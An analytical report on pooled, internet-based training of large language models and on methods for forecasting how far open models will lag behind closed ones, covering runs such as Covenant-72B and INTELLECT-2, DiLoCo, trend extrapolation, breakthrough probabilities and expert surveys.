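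Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory problem by giving each computer only some of the model's layers. The first computer runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next. The last computer measures the error, and corrections travel back along the chain. Several computers can hold the same layers, so the system can route work around one that fails. But data must cross the internet between each computer and the next in the chain for every batch, instead of once per round.

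Compression helps here too. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that Macrocosmos, a company that trains models this way, shrank the activations passing between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Larger models also make the problem easier, because the chips do more calculation for every byte they send. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that leave it but quadruples the calculation inside it.

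### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A central group of machines sends out the model's current weights. Contributors use them to attempt the tasks and send back the text. A program scores the attempts, and the central group adjusts the weights. If the process is asynchronous, contributors keep working with a version that is often two to five updates old instead of waiting for the new weights. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes of text, whereas the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model are about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Most of the traffic is therefore the occasional download of new weights.

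The company Prime Intellect tested this with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 contributed nodes generated attempts, supplying about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. However, it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open model Alibaba had already trained. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, pooled computers could likewise improve the last weights those developers had released, which would be much cheaper than pretraining a new model. This inference rests on a fairly small model, though. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more chips just to run well, so few contributors could generate attempts with a model of that size.

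### The largest runs

Several groups have pretrained models over the internet. The compute for each run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | approved contributors |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | approved contributors |
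| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | anyone with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Macrocosmos, from several rental firms |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | anyone, mostly with consumer chips |

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the year's largest completed run of this kind by compute. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so their chips were working 94% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size.

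The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Since anyone could join, some participants might send useless updates to collect the reward. A validator program therefore sampled the contributions and measured how much each improved the model. It marked down any participant whose update helped more with random text than with the text it was assigned to train on, because this suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work. In an average round, 24 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted 17.

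Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7%, and Consilience did no better than guessing. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024. It matched Llama 2 with only about half as much training text, but its developers had better public data, so the result doesn't prove that training over the internet preserves quality. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored well below K2, a centrally trained model of similar size, on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) but beat it at following instructions.

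The Pluralis run allowed a closer comparison because Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model centrally. The pooled model's loss stayed close to the reference model's throughout, even though computers joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. For the same nominal computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer chips.

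Orion-100B is the largest of these models by parameters. Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money, by which point it had used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. The run still showed that 48 single chips in five American data centres could train a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Cruz points out that a participant could join such a run for $1.25 an hour, compared with about $50 an hour for Covenant's eight B200s. But Macrocosmos rented reliable, identical chips and had not yet opened the system to strangers at this scale. When it let anyone join a 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, overload and attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

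0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit connections, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It began training the model again in public in March 2026. A parameter count doesn't settle the dispute, as Orion shows, because a huge model trained on very little text isn't useful.

The part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B went through a governance crisis and then planned a training run with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). At a Bittensor summit in September, developers announced results that included a much smaller 8-billion-parameter run on gaming cards that cost $6,500 (BrandingBuzz.Agency, *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter*, 2026).

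A single donor is providing more computing power for open training than any of these networks has. In September 2026, Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs, began training a 535-billion-parameter model on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Training it would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B took.

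### How far pooled computing could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in pooled runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, Epoch expected pooled runs to catch up around the middle of 2031.

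Epoch thinks bandwidth won't prevent training on computers with many owners. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the techniques for reducing communication: it sent 8-bit updates, and it sent them only every 100 steps. With 4-bit updates and only a quarter of the numbers sent, the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so such a run would use 64 times the compute. Letting the computers keep training while they exchange data might double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. The run would then use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used for Grok 4. SparseLoCo compresses updates much more than this calculation assumes, and it has since worked at a fairly large scale in training Covenant-72B. Epoch acknowledges that many of the techniques haven't yet been proven at scale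 or in combination.

It expresses less confidence that anyone could gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train models, but they show how much equipment a network can attract by paying its participants.

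Epoch concludes that pooled runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the rapid growth could last another three to six years. Three to six years looks too long. At twentyfold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years, so pooled training could reach the Bitcoin-sized limit around the end of 2028. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would by then have reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, still well beyond what pooled training could match. Pooled training's growth may also have slowed already. Twentyfold annual growth from Consilience would have produced a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that.

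However, open developers can matter without matching the largest closed training run. As of October 2026, the largest Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what a network the size of Folding@home could supply in 100 days. Such a network could therefore replace much of the training compute behind today's best open models, though it would waste some compute through inefficiency and would still need the data and methods of those models' developers.

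Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* is more optimistic. Written when Meta was planning to buy 350,000 H100s, it compares electricity use instead of cost. Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, far more than any company's AI chips did at the time. But Bitcoin equipment is much cheaper per watt than AI equipment, so an AI network using as much power would have to spend many times more on chips than Bitcoin miners did. Owners of idle AI chips can also rent them to companies such as Anthropic, so a pooled network would have to outbid those companies or rely on the owners' goodwill.

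A network that pays its participants needs income, and selling access to a model is harder once anyone can download it. Pluralis proposes to keep the weights inside the network. In its system each participant holds only one stage of the model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without anyone assembling the complete weights. Thousands of people could own such a model together, but nobody could download it, so it would be a closed model with many owners. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights. The funding that could bring pooled training closest to the frontier may also give participants the strongest reason to keep the model closed.

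### Breakthroughs that would make pooling harder

DiLoCo works because current training methods allow copies of a model to diverge for a while. A new method might need every computer to have the latest weights at every step. Covenant-72B's figures suggest how much that would slow training. Each of its rounds consisted of 30 steps of about 40 seconds each, followed by a 70-second exchange. With an exchange after every step, the chips would have been working only 36% of the time, or less than 1% if the participants also couldn't compress their updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* points out that a method that works across distant sites will also work at one site, but a method that works at one site may not work across several. This is an inference about methods that don't yet exist, and the recent shift towards reinforcement learning has instead made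 training less dependent on having the latest weights.

Much larger models would hurt data parallelism but might help pipelines. By the 16-byte rule, each DiLoCo participant would need more than 160 B200s to hold a model with 2 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 is larger than that. Only organizations with at least a small data centre could join. A pipeline can spread the same model over many small computers, and researchers have measured that communication falls relative to calculation as models grow. None of the runs above tested a pipeline with trillions of parameters, though, and a longer chain would add delays and points where a computer could fail.

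Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are already harder to train when their experts are on different chips. Each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results, in both the forward and backward passes of every training step. Nvidia says this is why pretraining needs tightly connected chips. In its GB300 NVL72, a rack that makes 72 chips work as one, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, over 100,000 times the upload speed of a home connection. Nvidia sells these racks, but Marin's experience supports the claim. When Wojdyla and his colleagues spread the experts across such a rack, they could train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about the same number in use per token.

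Pooled training can avoid this traffic if every participant holds all the experts. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested DiLoCo this way on mixture-of-experts models that used up to 3.8 billion parameters per token, and it worked about as well as ordinary training. But each participant then needs enough memory for the whole model. If future designs send even more data between experts, or if chip makers gain more speed from connecting chips within a rack than from the chips themselves, scattered older chips will be less useful. That conclusion is also an inference, since most pooled runs so far have trained dense models on relatively ordinary machines.

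Private data would be a different problem. If the best training material came from customers' work with Claude or Codex, Anthropic and OpenAI could not send it to strangers' computers even if they wanted to help. Federated learning might get around this by training a model on each person's device and sending out only the changes to the model. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) surveys such systems and finds that most solve only one of the problems involved.

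### Breakthroughs that would make pooling easier

The most promising change for pooled training is the shift, already under way, toward spending more compute on generating attempts for reinforcement learning. As this share grows, more of the work can go to computers that rarely need to communicate. INTELLECT-2 demonstrated this for a model with 32 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether this would work for day-long programming tasks, because each contributor would also need to run the practice environment, and the central machines would have to check that the contributor had used the right model.

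Another possibility is a model whose experts can learn mostly on their own. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which each computer trains only some of the experts, so it needs less memory. An older scheme, Learning@home, also distributes experts between computers, but according to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, nobody had shown it working beyond 257 million parameters. If loosely connected experts worked as well as tightly connected ones at a thousand times that size, a participant with one or two chips could help train a very large model. That would be a breakthrough for pooled training, though closed companies could use the design too.

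### Companies use the same methods

Google DeepMind, which invented DiLoCo, is developing it for Google's own data centres. In ordinary training, one failed chip can halt all the others. If each chip fails once a year, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo, the version Google DeepMind published in April 2026, divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, combines them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the result. When a group fails, the others continue, and it catches up later.

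Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips, with some chips failing along the way. With the chips split into eight groups, their system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that can continue without the failed chips and 27% for a version that can't. They also trained a real 5-billion-parameter model under the simulated failures, and it scored 69.8% on a set of text tests, against 69.7% for ordinary training. The largest model in their comparison had 9 billion parameters, so the result is less certain at frontier scale. However, they report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

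*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Google can also use the method to combine old and new chips, or to add idle ones for a few hours. Because it owns the chips, it doesn't need to pay strangers or check their work.

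Companies can also lay their own cables and keep exchanging full gradients at every step. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would carry 6 petabits a second, 100 million times the speed of a home upload. It would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build, and add at most five days to a 100-day run. Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and in 2026 it introduced a network called Virgo to make a whole campus work as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

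Epoch expects companies to prefer a single large site as long as they can find enough electricity for it, because several sites need more permits and engineering and have more parts that can break. When no single site can get enough electricity, methods that tolerate slow links and failures will let companies keep growing. The 10-gigawatt run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 15 times as much as a pooled network as well funded as Bitcoin's.

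## How forecasters deal with sudden changes

Forecasters can't account for the specifics of a training method that doesn't exist yet, but they can extend past trends, count how often other technologies have advanced suddenly, model what drives progress, or ask experts for probabilities. They have applied all these methods to AI, but rarely to the difference between open and closed models, so most of their results need some adapting before they apply to that difference.

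### Extending the trend

Extrapolation means assuming that progress will continue at its recent rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the figures needed to extrapolate the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla fitted growth curves to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind but that their time horizon doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. In 4.4 months at the closed pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

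If both trends continue, open models draw level after

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months

Mozilla's data ended on 1 September 2026, so open models would take the lead in late July 2027. Two years later, they would handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as closed models could.

The date depends heavily on small differences in the doubling time.

| Doubling time of open models | Time until they draw level |
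|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 3.9 months | 11 months |
| 4.5 months | 20 months |
| 5 months | 44 months |
| 5.5 months | never |

A curve fitted across a change of method can also make a one-time jump look like steady growth. Suppose open models improve at the same pace as closed ones, except that at some point in a two-year period they cut their lag by ten months, perhaps because DeepSeek learned to train reasoning models. Measured over the whole period, their doubling time would be 3.9 months. That faster growth would come from closing most of a gap, which followers can do by copying, so it would give no reason to expect open models to overtake closed ones.

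Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and its chief technology officer has described the whole report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. The measure of the gap can also change. Mozilla's chart of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed the best open model three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in the index, and Kimi K3 scored nine points below Claude Fable 5.1. The two figures are not comparable, so forecasters cannot simply extend the old trend line.

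Time horizons also don't translate directly into useful work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Extrapolation partly accounts for jumps, because past jumps are already part of the slope. Anyone who extends Mozilla's curves assumes that future breakthroughs will come about as often as before and will benefit open and closed developers in the same proportions.

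### How often other technologies have jumped

Forecasters can also start from history. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt advances in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, the trend predicts 610 today. A new record of 800 is 190 units above that, or 95 years early. The group called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

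Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

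Neither of its two AI cases contained even a moderate jump. Chess programs' ratings showed none between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on only two years of earlier contest results.

These results are weak evidence about whether the open–closed balance could change abruptly, because AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is too high. Epoch AI's general index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, while the gap between open and closed models was about 8. Even Claude Mythos Preview was only seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. A breakthrough could triple open models' lag and still fall far below the threshold.

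AI Impacts also found cases in which progress stayed faster after a jump. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If an AI breakthrough had that effect, the capability gap would keep widening even if followers stayed the same number of months behind.

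### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

A forecaster can use a lower threshold by counting breakthroughs in AI itself. The three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe contain two changes of approach in roughly four years, first to reasoning models and then to agents. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

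Two sudden changes in four years is a rate of 0.5 a year, so the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.6 breakthroughs a year, which puts the chance of a breakthrough within two years between 16% and 96%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Counting only reasoning models gives 39%, while counting four breakthroughs in the same period gives 86%. The formula also assumes a constant rate. If AI doubled the rate at which researchers make breakthroughs, the two-year chance would rise from 63% to 86%.

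Even a reliable figure would leave out who makes the breakthrough. Suppose closed developers make three of every four breakthroughs and keep them secret, while open developers make and publish the rest. There is then a 53% chance of at least one secret breakthrough in two years and a 22% chance of at least one published breakthrough.

How long a secret lasts is also missing. If each breakthrough stays exclusive for *D* years, a closed developer has at least one exclusive breakthrough for a fraction 1 − e^(−0.375*D*) of the time.

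| How long each breakthrough stays exclusive | Chance of a new one within two years | Share of the time with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 53% | 12% |
| 8 months | 53% | 22% |
| 3 years | 53% | 68% |

Closed developers make breakthroughs equally often in every row, but open models' prospects differ greatly from row to row. Open models lagged by four to eleven months after o1, which points towards the upper rows. A breakthrough could belong in the last row if outputs don't reveal it or if a company uses it only for its own research.

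The effect of a secret efficiency gain also depends on its size. By the formula used for compute, a tenfold gain adds as much as ten months to a follower's lag, while a 1.4-fold gain adds about six weeks, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between releases.

### Modelling what causes a jump

Some forecasters try to explain why progress would suddenly speed up instead of treating it as chance. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI could become superhuman. It also maintains a computer model in which AI does a growing share of AI research, so progress can accelerate sharply without any one major breakthrough.

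The project's main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task.

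The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, then estimated the date of the milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
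| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check.

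Another problem with the last method is that it keeps only runs the forecasters had thought very unlikely three months earlier. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Something unlikely may have happened, but a surprise of that size is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

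Others were surprised too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

AI Futures Project's researchers pushed their forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one researcher's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see "huge weaknesses" in basing the date on METR's time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. In that method, the part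 of the speed-up above 1 keeps doubling, so engineers who are 1.5 times as fast would become 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast.

Some people who accept METR's finding still doubt the November forecast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that the automated researchers would soon master everything else, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. He also suspects that more compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

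All these dates concern the leading company, so they don't directly predict how far behind anyone else will be. The earlier formula for a leader that speeds up gives a rough estimate. Suppose a closed developer starts four months ahead, its research becomes five times as fast, and open developers get the same boost six months later. The gap grows to 28 months of progress at the old pace, which open developers can cover in 5.6 months at the new pace. The result depends heavily on how long open developers wait for the boost, which the AI Futures Project's milestone dates don't include.

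Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the training method, and possibly the weights. Such a theft could end the company's exclusive access early, though whoever stole the weights might not publish them.

### Asking experts

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). Panellists can account for a possible jump however they like, but a single median can't show whether they expected steady progress or a small chance of a dramatic jump.

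The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) includes two questions on METR's time horizons, this time for 80% success.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next few months but differed by up to nine years on the later date. All three medians for the end of 2026 now look low. On Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours by early that year, though the panel worked from a baseline of 1.5 hours.

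The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is larger still. The median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it does so this century. The AI Futures Project's forecast was for a different question, and the panellists answered theirs before METR published its findings, but neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of two decades. Many panellists evidently thought a rapid acceleration was much less likely than the AI Futures Project did.

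The panel has already missed one sudden advance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis a year later. This early success suggests that the panel put too much of the probability in later years, though it doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate.

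The panel is of little direct help on open models. A 2025 wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of large data centres. The June 2026 wave covered AI's effects on society, dates for general AI and METR's time horizons. The institute doesn't list the lag between open and closed models among the topics of either wave. Panellists who expect rapid progress could think either that one company will keep the advances to itself or that everyone will soon have them.

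FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with the help of AI, considers it plausible that an open model could briefly take first place during a lull in closed releases. But it notes that the large Western companies seem increasingly inclined to protect their best models.

If open models are four months behind, they catch up only when closed labs go about four months without releasing a better model. Closed frontier models have recently appeared every 51 days on average. If releases were perfectly regular, a gap of four months would never occur. If they came at random with the same average, about one gap in ten would be longer than that. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, since companies work to schedules but sometimes have to delay a model.

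### Reading beliefs from bond prices

Investors also back their beliefs about AI with money. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for signs of those beliefs in the interest rates on long-term US bonds around the release of 47 models (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025.

In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if investors come to expect either great abundance or human extinction, because both make saving for the future less worthwhile. But an earlier study of mostly closed models found that rates fell around their release. Björkegren also found a median fall of about 0.1 percentage points for closed models, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. Around open releases, rates rose by about the same amount.

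Whether the models' weights were open made the clearest difference. The models' quality, their distance from the frontier and whether they were Chinese did not seem to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. Another is that companies borrow more to build their own systems when they can download a model, which would push interest rates up without any change in beliefs about the distant future.

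The result is fragile. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to roughly twice the number of trading days in the period, so many overlap. Björkegren uses a regression to separate the effects of different releases, but this works only if those effects add together. In some tests, he could not clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the existing trend. Release dates might also have coincided with other economic news by chance. The sample leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, which have since become two of the most important open developers.

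Market prices are useful for studying sudden changes because they should respond only to what investors didn't already expect. But they can't show how far investors expect open models to lag behind closed ones. A bond price combines beliefs about growth, inflation and government borrowing, and Björkegren doesn't claim to extract a forecast of the gap from it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

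Forecasts old enough to check give some idea of what goes wrong. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study completed at the end of 2022, Ben Cottier examined how rivals copied OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released an equally good model, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3, and even then researchers needed Meta's approval to download it. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle had been the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of skilled people. Google and DeepMind had plenty of compute and skilled people, and their main obstacle seems to have been not knowing that such a model would be worth building.

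Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models, and a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best ones. So far both forecasts look right. OpenAI never explained how it trained o1, and Google keeps its strongest models closed. But open models didn't take even longer to catch up, because other companies published instead. Cottier had noticed an early example in GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu announced in August 2022. He thought it was probably better than GPT-3, although people still needed approval to download it. Zhipu went on to make GLM-5.3.

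Two years later, Cottier led a study for Epoch AI that put the best open models about a year behind. TIME reported in November 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and that the gap could shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. The gap did shrink, but DeepSeek, an unexpected company, closed much of it by releasing R1 three months before Llama 4.

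The improvement was also smaller than the headline fall from twelve months to three. Epoch AI's three-month average, published in October 2025, included much of the period for which the earlier study had found a lag of a year. Part of the fall came from a change in how Epoch measured the lag. A forecast of "less than six months by late 2025" could have been right or wrong depending on which method the judge used.

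Some correct forecasts don't show how well forecasters anticipate surprises. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* contest, 63 people gave a 99% chance that an open model would match GPT-4 before 2027, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes". According to Epoch, Llama 3.1 405B had already matched GPT-4 in July 2024, before the contest began, so near-certainty was reasonable.

The most exact prediction was partly a joke. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) was written about six months before that date. Open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and Dborin extended the trend in a straight line until it reached zero on 3 December. He jokingly advised readers to cash in their pensions, then explained why they shouldn't. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks,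 the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown moderately.

The headline forecast failed, because no open model was in the lead on the predicted date. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that date. A day later, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The flat line that Dborin drew through all 18 benchmarks did much better than the headline forecast.

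A slightly different line through the same index would have produced a different date. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measured the lag at each record-setting open release. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in the spring of 2027.

### Stating a forecast that allows for a jump

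A forecast needs a question that someone can settle later. "Will open models catch up?" could refer to one benchmark or many, and to a lead of a day or a year. A better question would be "How many months before 31 December 2028 did a publicly available closed model first match that day's best downloadable model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index?" The forecaster should also say what happens if Epoch changes the index, since Artificial Analysis changed its own within weeks of Mozilla's report.

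The answer can then have separate branches. Suppose the lag is three months when no closed developer has an exclusive breakthrough and 13 months when one does. If such breakthroughs arrive at the rate assumed earlier and stay exclusive for eight months, the forecast is:

- a 78% chance of a lag of about three months;
- a 22% chance of a lag of about 13 months.

The average is 5.2 months, which is unlikely to be close to the actual lag in either case. A forecaster who published only the average would seem to predict a slightly longer lag, when they actually expect little change but think a much longer lag is quite possible.

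The three months in the first branch should come from periods without an exclusive breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives an average for all of early 2026, which may already include the effects of a recent advance. Adding ten months for future breakthroughs to that average could count some of the effect twice.

A forecast needs a separate branch for decisions about publication. If the leading open developers stopped releasing weights at the end of 2027 and nobody replaced them, open models would be more than a year behind closed ones by the end of 2028, however good those developers' private models were. The forecast also needs a branch for an open breakthrough, with an estimate of how long closed developers would take to copy it.

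Branches also help forecasters respond to news in proportion. Suppose a new closed model appears and no open developer has matched it after six months. If a delay that long occurs in 80% of cases with an exclusive breakthrough and 20% of cases without one, the estimated chance of a breakthrough rises from 22% to 53%. That still leaves a 47% chance that the delay has an ordinary cause, such as a shortage of chips or a late release. If open developers then matched the model in the seventh month, the forecaster could lower the estimate again and would have one more measurement of how long such a lead lasts.
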